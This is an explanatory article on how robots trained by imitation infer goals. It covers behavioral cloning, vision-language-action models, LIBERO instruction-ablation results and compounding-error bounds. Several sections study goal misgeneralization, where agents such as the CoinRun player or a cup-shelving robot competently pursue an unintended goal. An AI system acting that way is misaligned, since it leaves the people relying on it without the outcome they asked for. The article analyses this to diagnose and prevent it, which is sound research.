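# What robots trained on demonstrations infer as the goal, and when it misleads them

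## What a robot learns from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. A person performs a task many times, a computer records each attempt, and a learning algorithm fits a function to the recordings. Roboticists call each recording a demonstration and the fitted function a policy. The policy takes the robot's current observations and any instruction, and returns the robot's next actions. In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from the demonstrator's observations, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

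Most robot foundation models, which are large policies that cover many tasks and often many robot bodies, start out this way. One of the latest, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, controls robots ranging from tabletop arms to full humanoids. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, announced in November 2026, a humanoid using it sorted car parts with 96% success, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It is less reliable at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, where it succeeds 52% of the time and the earlier baseline always failed, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

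### How people record demonstrations

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot itself while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Every observation is therefore paired with an action that the robot can repeat exactly. Collecting this data is slow, because each hour of it takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time, but companies have still collected a lot of it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, puts the robot data behind π0, a 2024 model from Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours, and the robot data behind LingBot-VLA, a 2026 model, at about 20,000.

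People can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held gripper. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such device, UMI, as a parallel-jaw gripper that tracks its own movement. A person does the task holding the gripper, and the recorded movement shows where a robot's gripper would have to go. Kareer and colleagues object that such devices are cumbersome to use and make it hard to work naturally.

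Human video takes the least effort from the demonstrator but gives the robot the least information. Egocentric video, filmed by a camera worn by the person doing the task, contains no robot actions, so researchers have to reconstruct them. Kareer and colleagues used software to recover the movement of the head camera and the 3D positions of points on the hands, then treated the path of the palm and two fingers as that of an imaginary gripper. They could not easily estimate how far a hand had closed around an object, so the robot learned gripping from robot data alone. Egocentric video is available in large quantities, though, and NVIDIA added 20,000 hours of it to the training of its GR00T N1.7 model.

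All of these recordings contain some version of what a person saw and did, but not what the person wanted. Someone who carries a cup to the sink may be clearing the table, washing the cup or making room for a laptop, and the camera footage can be the same in each case.

### The behavioral cloning objective

Write $o$ for an observation, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action that the demonstrator took, and $D$ for the whole set of demonstrations. Behavioral cloning looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

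$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,\,\ell,\,a)\sim D}\big[\,L\big(\pi(o,\ell),\,a\big)\,\big]$$

Here the loss $L$ measures how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the demonstrations. If the policy outputs probabilities, the loss can be the negative log-likelihood. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) states the usual objective for large robot policies in this form, as maximising the log-probability of the demonstrated actions given the observation and the instruction.

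The formula has no term for reward, none for the purpose of the task, and none for the reason behind any single action. It helps to set it beside the objective that the engineers actually care about. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, a set of simulated household tasks that has become the field's most common test, write that objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_t,\,a_t\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} g(s_t)\Big]$$

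where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $H$ is the time limit, and $g$ equals 1 when the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. Learning from so sparse a signal is hard, so Liu and colleagues trained by behavioral cloning instead, and they call the cloning loss a surrogate.

One of their tasks is to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl in it. The task file defines $g$ as two conditions, an open drawer and the bowl inside it, and the simulator ends the run once both hold. During training, the cloned policy receives 50 recordings of a person steering a simulated arm, but not those conditions. A policy that reproduces the movements fits the recordings equally well whether it has learned "bowl into drawer", "dark round thing towards the cabinet" or just a path through the air.

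The instruction is only one more input in the formula, so it does not necessarily supply the missing purpose. Using it lowers the loss only where it improves the prediction of the next action. If the camera image already determines the next movement, a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its loss. Liu and colleagues found an early hint of this in their own small networks, which did no better with an encoding of the full task description than with an encoding of just the task number.

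Purpose does enter training indirectly, through the choice of data. For the second stage of training π0.5, Physical Intelligence kept only successful household episodes under a length limit, so someone's idea of success helped determine which recordings the network saw. Within each recording, however, the loss treats the demonstrator's habits the same as the movements the task requires.

### The demonstrator's states and the robot's own

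The cloning loss also averages over the states that the demonstrators reached, while the goal objective averages over the states that the policy reaches when it is in control, which depend on its own earlier actions. If a robot stops a centimetre short of a cup, the next camera image may show the gripper somewhere no demonstrator put it, and training has placed no direct constraint on what the policy does there. One small error can then lead to a larger one, a problem called compounding errors. A low loss on the recordings is therefore only indirect evidence of how well the policy will act in the states it reaches itself.

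This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets when it acts. Changes in the surroundings can also cause it, even when the robot has made no mistake. Kadam and Parsa describe LIBERO-Plus, a modified version of the LIBERO tests, in which changing the camera angle or the arm's starting pose cuts several leading models' success rates from about 95% to under 30%.

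The standard remedy is broader training data, which works to a degree. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, holding constant the number of distinct samples each version saw, and tested them in mock homes absent from the data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control model whose training data included the test homes. That result depended on the rest of the training mixture, since a model trained on the 104 locations alone did significantly worse. Broad data narrows the gap between the states a policy sees in training and those it meets in use, but it doesn't determine which goal the policy has learned to pursue in either.

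### Inside a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on web data to connect images with text. Researchers hope that knowledge of what a plate or a drying rack looks like will help the policy handle one. π0.5, a well-documented example, runs in a loop.

1. The model receives images from cameras on the robot's wrists and body, the current configuration of the joints, grippers and base, and a prompt such as "put away the dishes".
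2. The backbone, a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters, predicts a short subtask in text, for instance "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, turns the images, the robot's configuration and the subtask into an action chunk: 50 future actions predicted at once.
4. The robot carries out actions from the chunk at 50 per second. Simple feedback controllers track the target positions, with no separate motion planner or collision detector.
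5. The cameras supply new images and the model predicts again, choosing subtasks less often than it produces actions.

Robots use action chunks partly because large VLAs run only a few times a second, while an arm needs commands far more often to move smoothly. But during each chunk, the robot acts on an old observation.

The action expert works by flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in frontier systems. In training, the algorithm takes a demonstrated chunk $a$, draws random noise $\omega$ of the same size, and mixes them:

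$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated chunk. The network receives the mixture, the observation and the text, and is trained to predict $\omega - a$, the difference between the noise and the demonstrated chunk. When the robot is running, there is no demonstrated chunk, so the expert starts from fresh noise and subtracts a little of the predicted difference at each of ten steps, ending with a movement the robot can execute.

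If half the demonstrators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a network trained to give a single answer with the least squared error would aim for the middle and hit the vase. Flow matching starts from noise so that the policy can commit to one side or the other. This matches the distribution of the demonstrators' actions better, but those actions are still the target, so flow matching doesn't change what the robot learns about the goal.

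The same caution applies to the subtask text in step 2, such as "Pick up the plate," because the model learned to write subtasks by imitation too. Black and colleagues had people label the recordings with subtasks, and had expert users steer a trained robot in real time by choosing one verbal command after another. The text is a prediction of what those people would have written or said at that point, though it reads like a statement of intent and this model's low-level actions do depend on it. The original prompt affects the arms only through the subtask.

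### World-action models

A world-action model (WAM) starts from video where a VLA starts from images and text. It is a policy trained to predict future video as well as actions, usually on top of a network that has learned to generate video. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, a VLA learns $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of an action chunk given the present observation and instruction. A WAM learns

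$$p(O_{t+1:t+k},\, A_t \mid o_t,\, \ell_t)$$

the joint probability of the next $k$ frames and the action chunk. Its training signal therefore includes how cloth folds and how cups tip over, which a VLA can pick up only through robot actions. On the other side of the ledger, video models bring weaker language and reasoning.

Designs differ in how tightly they tie the video to the actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) distinguishes four arrangements. Some models generate a video of the future and then work out which actions would produce it. Others pass the video network's internal features to an action predictor. A third group generates frames and actions together in a single model, and a fourth uses video prediction only as an extra training task. Fast-WAM belongs to the fourth group, and it produces actions without generating any frames when it controls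 a robot (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, *Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026).

A model that predicts a video of a plate arriving in the sink gets the same kind of training as one that outputs a list of joint angles, even though the video looks more like a goal. The video model learned which frames tended to follow which, and nothing in its training objective marks the plate's arrival as the goal.

### The LIBERO benchmark

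Much of the evidence about what these policies have learned comes from LIBERO. The original release has 130 tasks for a simulated arm, each with a written instruction and 50 teleoperated demonstrations. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Liu and colleagues designed the first three to vary one thing at a time, while Long contains tasks with more steps.

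The suites differ in how easily the robot can identify the task from the scene. In Goal, all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. In the other suites, the image alone is almost enough. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by deleting the instruction. The table gives their success rates for π0.5.

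| Suite | What differs between its tasks | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | Which object to pick up and place | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | What to do in one fixed scene | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| Long | Longer tasks of mixed kinds | 92.4% | 71.6% |

The 10.2% in Goal is about what a robot would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. Results in the other suites vary widely between models. Without an instruction, the older π0 fell to between 15% and 28% in those suites, while OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open VLA, still completed 98.2% of the Object tasks. Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence and found a similar gap between Goal and the other suites. π0.5 scored 11.7% in Goal and 64.9% to 78.6% in the others. The two WAMs they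 tested also did worst in Goal, at 4.8% and 12.0%.

This matters for interpreting published average scores, which now cluster between 97% and 99%. Fang and colleagues' figures imply that OpenVLA-OFT would still average about 91% if it used the instruction in Goal but had none in the other three suites.

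## What it means for a cloned robot to have the wrong goal

OpenVLA-OFT completed nearly all the LIBERO Object tasks with no instruction, so it was clearly skilled at something. If a person had asked for a different object in the same scene, it might have fetched the usual one just as smoothly. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The first formal definition was for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A cloned robot never receives a reward, so the definition has to be adjusted somewhat.

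### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, the program that plays the game, on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

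A success rate alone could have hidden this. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a script that just kept moving right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. The agent probably got most of its coins by accident, and its small lead could come from being better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues ran their own version and found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

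It is harder to tell what the agent was pursuing instead. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better. But the critic, a second part of the same system that learns to estimate future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same training.

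Langosco and colleagues distinguish having the wrong goal from a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. Shah and colleagues caused a capability failure in a game by turning the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did. One treats the agent as optimizing some reward $R$. The other treats it as a "device" $d$, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or devices with prior weights $\eta$:

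$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new conditions but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is still larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a test with scripted walkers in a small grid, one that always went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, the same as one that followed the goal wherever it moved. For a walker that could follow only one path and otherwise moved at random, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it can't simply be run on a household robot.

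### A definition that does not need a reward

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as training on a small amount of extra data, gets it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in new conditions, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent either goal internally or to want to pursue it.

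Shah and colleagues take the intended goal from the score used in training, but cloned robots need another source. The training score works in CoinRun because the reward for touching a coin applies in every level, including those the agent never played. The behavioral cloning loss is undefined in a scene that nobody recorded, so someone has to supply the intended goal, either by asking the demonstrators or by writing a success condition like LIBERO's open drawer with a bowl in it.

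With that change, the notation of Armstrong and colleagues carries over. Let $E$ be the training scenes and $E'$ the new ones. Let $R$ score the intended goal and $R'$ some other goal, and let $\pi^R$ be a policy that does as well as possible by $R$. A policy $\pi$ has misgeneralized its goal if

$$\pi|_{E}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{E}\approx\pi^{R}|_{E} \qquad\text{but}\qquad \pi|_{E'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{E'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

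The policy behaves in both sets of scenes as if it were pursuing $R'$, which looks the same as pursuing $R$ only in training. It makes no difference whether the policy ever received $R$ as a reward.

Shah and colleagues give a toy example that is close to imitation learning. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that would explain them. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. But both times she took a night flight because it was the only one without stops. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will book expensive night flights for her.

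### Why demonstrations leave the goal open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out someone's reward function from their behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when the behaviour is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy.

Suppose that there are finitely many states, with a reward for each listed in the vector $R$. Let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, let $P_a$ hold the same probabilities when the person always takes action $a$, and let $\gamma<1$ discount later rewards. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$, each entry of the following is at least zero (lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the same condition with the signs reversed):

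$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward from that state onward. The condition therefore requires that no one-step departure from the policy leads to a higher expected value. If every state has the same reward $c$, every state has value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so no departure changes the expected value and the left side is zero for any policy. A constant reward thus makes all behaviour optimal, including the behaviour the observer saw.

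Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding two preferences that don't come from the demonstrations. They favoured rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Behavioral cloning never computes a reward, but it starts from the same kind of data, and usually much less of it. Something other than the demonstrations, such as the network's architecture, its pretraining or chance, therefore has to determine which goal the robot acts on.

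The practical problem comes from goals that lead to the same actions in every demonstrated scene but different actions elsewhere. Constant rewards are not a practical concern, because nobody supposes that the person putting away a cup was indifferent to where it went.

Take a robot whose demonstrations all begin with a red cup on an otherwise bare table, an empty shelf on the left and a shelf full of books on the right. They all end with the cup on the left shelf. At least four goals fit:

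- A: put the red cup on the left shelf.
- B: put a cup of any colour on the left shelf.
- C: put a red object of any kind on the left shelf.
- D: put the red cup on the emptier shelf.

More recordings of the same kind would fit all four just as well. To separate them, someone has to change the scene.

| Goals to separate | Test scene | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A blue cup alone on the table | A: leave it. B: put it on the left shelf |
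| A and C | A red bowl alone on the table | A: leave it. C: put it on the left shelf |
| B and C | A blue cup beside a red bowl | B: take the cup. C: take the bowl |
| D and any of A, B or C | The red cup, with the books moved to the left shelf | D: use the right shelf. A, B and C: use the left |

Each of these counterfactual tests changes the scene so that a different action becomes right for at least one of the goals. The first two are weaker than they look, because no demonstration ever showed the robot leaving something alone. A robot that shelves the blue cup may be doing the only thing it learned to do. A fairer test would offer both cups many times, swapping their positions, to see whether the robot always picks the red one.

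The table also lists only goals that a person would think of. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. A digital image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. Many agents seemed to have learned to spot the line in just one of these channels. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem. The choice of channel could change with the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training levels. In one comparison,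 the choice of channel explained only a little over half of the variation between agents. But a robot that had learned to look for high values in the red channel might also go for a white cup, and few people would think to test that.

Demonstrations that separate the goals can also be too rare to affect what the robot learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. If the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can end with the wrong policy. A cloning loss is also an average, so a few recordings with the books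 on the left may hardly affect it. That makes the wrong goal possible, but not necessarily likely. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly.

### Whether a cloned policy has a goal at all

There is a natural objection to all this, which is that a cloned robot has no goal to get wrong. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. A system has a goal only if it represents some outcome internally and chooses actions because they lead to that outcome.
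2. Behavioral cloning fits a mapping from observations to actions, and its loss never refers to outcomes.
3. A mapping can reproduce the actions of someone with a goal without representing that goal.
4. So a cloned policy has no goal, and what looks like a wrong goal is just a bad prediction in an unfamiliar scene.

Premises 2 and 3 seem to me to describe training accurately, but they only support the conclusion that a cloned policy *need not* have a goal.

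A network may learn to represent outcomes because doing so helps it predict what people do next. Finding out whether it has requires studying the network rather than the training loss.

The main disagreement is over Premise 1. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) examines simple simulated creatures and concludes that their apparent intentions lie in the observer, because having a goal of one's own requires an integrated causal structure that some of the creatures lack. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) is less strict, and counts as a goal any learned representation that plays a role like that of a reward model. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals are wholly inside a system, and point out that a mouse can search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow.

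Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, but did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its raw weights. This is weak evidence about large robot policies, where researchers would normally examine the network's activity as it runs, but it does show that a network can perform a task without that task being evident from its weights.

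For practical purposes, engineers can set premise 1 aside and define a policy's goal as the outcome it keeps producing as conditions vary. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes this as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a question of how well that description models it. This makes the objection testable. If the robot has stored only a set of movements, it should fail when someone moves the cup and blocks the usual path. If it finds another way to the left shelf, "it is trying to put the cup on the left shelf" predicts its behaviour better than a list of movements does.

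The definition needs a rule to exclude trivial outcomes. An outcome should count only if the robot could have prevented it. Without this rule, the robot's arm staying attached to its base would count, since every run also ends that way. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem with a mouse in a maze where every route ends in a black hole, so random wandering is a perfect strategy for reaching it.

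The definition also cannot single out one goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, and any finite set of tests will fail to distinguish some pair of goals like these. An observer also cannot be certain from the tests how the robot would behave in untested conditions, how a second robot trained with a different random seed would behave, or whether anything inside the network represents the outcome.

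Finally, a robot can pursue an outcome without achieving it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests VLAs on tasks that no longer make sense because the instruction conflicts with the scene. Even when the models failed the original task, they often still moved toward its target, starting along much the same path as in a normal run. Someone who looked only at the final state could have concluded that the models were no longer pursuing the task.

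### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

This suggests a single test for robot failures. The tester changes the scene in a way that ought to change the robot's movements, runs the robot in it many times, and records where the arm goes and where the objects end up. The tester then checks whether the runs keep heading for one outcome, whether that outcome is the intended one, and whether the robot can achieve the intended one.

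Suppose the cup-shelving robot keeps dropping the cup. When someone moves the cup, the gripper follows it, closes on it and drops it again on the way to the correct shelf. This is a failure of capability, because the robot is pursuing the right outcome but lacks the skill to reach it.

A robot that drifts off course, by contrast, starts towards the cup, misses slightly, and ends up somewhere different on each run, so there is no consistent outcome to call a goal. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can drift like this even when its imitation error is low.

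A robot that relies on a spurious cue, something that merely accompanied the right action in the demonstrations, has a wrong goal by this test only if the cue leads it to competently pursue the wrong outcome. A robot that has learned to put the cup wherever a certain lamp is has a wrong goal, because moving the lamp will make it place the cup neatly on the wrong shelf. A robot that has learned to move whenever the lamp is on does not, because switching the lamp off may simply leave it frozen, which is not competent pursuit of anything.

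A robot most clearly has the wrong goal when it competently completes the wrong task. If it is told to wash a cup but reliably shelves it from many starting positions, and it can wash cups in other scenes, then it has the skill to do what it was told but is pursuing a different goal.

Whether a failure counts as a wrong goal can depend on how finely one describes the goal. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) describes a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes them. The paper classes this as misalignment, which it treats as a question of whether a robot should do something, not whether it could. By the test above, the diagnosis depends on whether the robot can grip gently. If it handles eggs without breaking them, it has probably learned "pick up the bag" where its owner meant "pick up the bag and keep the chips whole". If it crushes everything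 it picks up, the problem is its grip rather than its goal.

It matters which kind of failure a robot has because the two need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of a policy that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is good. Improving the world model should reduce failures of capability, but if the model of what is good is wrong, the policy gets better at pursuing the wrong thing. Similarly, better grasping would help the robot that drops cups, but it would make the robot that uses the wrong shelf do so more reliably.

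Researchers have begun to sort real robot failures along similar lines. *APT* (2026), which presents a new way of training VLAs, reports 20 trials in which each policy had to carry out a chain of tasks. π0.5 failed all 20 through language errors, getting the task wrong 12 times and the target within the task 8 times. The APT policy succeeded in 13 and had only one physical failure. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found nearly the reverse for π0.5 on different tasks, with the lowest rate of semantic failures among the policies tested but a fairly high rate of unstable grasps and repeated movements. Whether a model's main weakness is its skill or its goal therefore depends partly on the test. Misreading an instruction is also not enough to show that a robot has the wrong goal, since a robot that picks a different wrong object each time has no consistent goal.

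### Causal confusion is a mechanism, not an outcome

Robotics papers often attribute wrong behaviour to causal confusion, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, define it as attending to features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not influence them. The usual example is a driving policy that brakes because the brake light is on. Causal confusion describes how a policy chooses its actions, while goal misgeneralization describes what those actions bring about in new conditions. The two can occur together, as with the robot that puts the cup wherever the lamp is, or separately.

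The copycat problem is an example of causal confusion without a wrong goal. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that are given their recent history and learn to predict the next action from the previous one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a closely related problem in driving, which it calls the inertia problem, where a policy that is given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A car that never pulls away at a green light for this reason shows causal confusion, but it isn't skilfully driving to some other destination.

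Alice's booking assistant, by contrast, uses the right features but gets her attitude to two of them backwards. Cost, stops and night travel all influence her choices, so removing spurious features from her records would not help, because there are none. The assistant needs a record of Alice choosing between two non-stop flights.

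## Compounding errors: small mistakes that take the robot off the demonstrated path

A robot that copies the demonstrator almost perfectly in every recorded situation can still fail, because its small mistakes put it in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. This can happen even when the robot relies on the right cues and pursues the right goal.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes an example from the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove around the track while a computer saved the screen images and steering angles, and a simple linear model learned to predict the angle from the image. The model was adequate for the job, and it had learned well by the usual standards of machine learning, since its error on recordings held back from training was close to its training error. It still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recordings fixed this.

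In most machine learning, a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next one. But once the kart had steered slightly wrong, the next image looked different from most of the training images, and the kart soon reached the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the robot is off course and 0 if it isn't. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ the clone. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the clone would choose a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator reaches:

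$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr_{s_t\sim\pi^*}\big[\hat\pi(s_t)\neq\pi^*(s_t)\big]$$

The bound then takes three steps.

1. Start the demonstrator and the clone in the same state, with the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions they pass through the same states, so if they never disagree, their runs cost the same.
2. If they disagree anywhere, the costs of the two runs can differ by at most $T$. The clone's expected extra cost is therefore at most $T$ times the probability of at least one disagreement.
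3. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is $T\varepsilon$.

Together these give

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T\cdot T\varepsilon\;=\;J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long the consequences of a mistake can last.

Take a robot that makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step and never finds its way back. The chance that it has gone off course by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, so over 100 steps the expected number of steps off course is

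$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big)\approx 37$$

This robot chooses correctly 99% of the time in demonstrated states, but on average it spends more than a third of a 100-step task lost. In a ten-step task, it would lose only about half a step, so making the task ten times longer makes the loss about 70 times larger. For the 100-step task, the bound is 100 lost steps, which is uninformative because the robot can't lose more steps than the task has. The bound becomes informative only when $\varepsilon T$ is well below 1.

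If each mistake instead costs one step and the robot then carries on as normal, the expected loss is $0.01\times100=1$ step.

Improving the quadratic bound requires further assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a 2006 example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its last output as input. Its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes.

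Ross and colleagues also show how much recovery is worth. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

If one slip can ruin the whole task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound does not improve. When the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly with $T$. But $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the clone reaches, which ordinary recordings don't measure, so the correction method DAgger has the expert label those states.

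Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as the time over which one mistake can keep causing trouble, rather than as the number of actions in the task. A robot stacking forty plates may carry out thousands of actions, but if it starts afresh with each plate, the relevant $T$ is the time spent on one plate.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The third step of the derivation can overcount, because it adds up the errors as if each one happened in a different run, when several might happen in the same one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid this by directly bounding the chance of any disagreement in a run. They train the clone with the negative log-likelihood, which is also the standard loss for language models. Minimising this loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole runs, not just of separate actions.

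Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ the most reward that a run can earn. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected reward lost}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not directly include the number of steps, $T$. If the robot earns a single point for finishing the task, $R$ is 1 and the bound is the same however long the task is. If it can earn a point at every step, $R$ equals $T$, and the bound grows linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically.

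This is compatible with the earlier result, which takes the error rate as given. The robot in the worked example has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps, and such a robot will do badly. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, extra demonstrations reduce this chance at a rate that doesn't depend on how long the runs are. They also prove that a learner that can question the expert during practice could not do better in general.

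The assumptions matter, and robots meet only some of them:

- The learner's set of policies has to include the demonstrator's exact policy. If it only comes close, the dependence on length can return.
- The policy has to use the same parameters throughout the run. Nearly all robot policies do. A learner that fits a separate policy for each step gets the factor of $T$ back.
- The demonstrator has to choose the same action every time in the same state. If the choices vary, as people's do, the loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. With a point available at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with $T^2$ again.

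To make sure that the set of policies included the expert, Foster and colleagues used a neural network as the expert in their experiments and gave the clone the same architecture with fresh weights. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not noticeably increase the clone's shortfall. Longer runs did increase it in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

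### Why continuous actions are harder

The main obstacle to applying this to robots is that any difference between the clone's action and the expert's counts as a disagreement. A clone can match the expert exactly on a game controller, which has only a few buttons. But a robot's commands are real numbers, so even aiming a tenth of a millimetre to one side counts as disagreeing.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a learner that sees exact values of an unknown function at $n$ random points and knows only that the function has no sudden jumps or very steep slopes. The learner's typical error can fall to about $1/n$, but its chance of getting the value at a new point exactly right is still zero. In the terms used above, $\varepsilon$ is 1 however good the clone is, so a bound based on exact agreement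 is useless. The analysis therefore has to track how the size of an error changes over a run.

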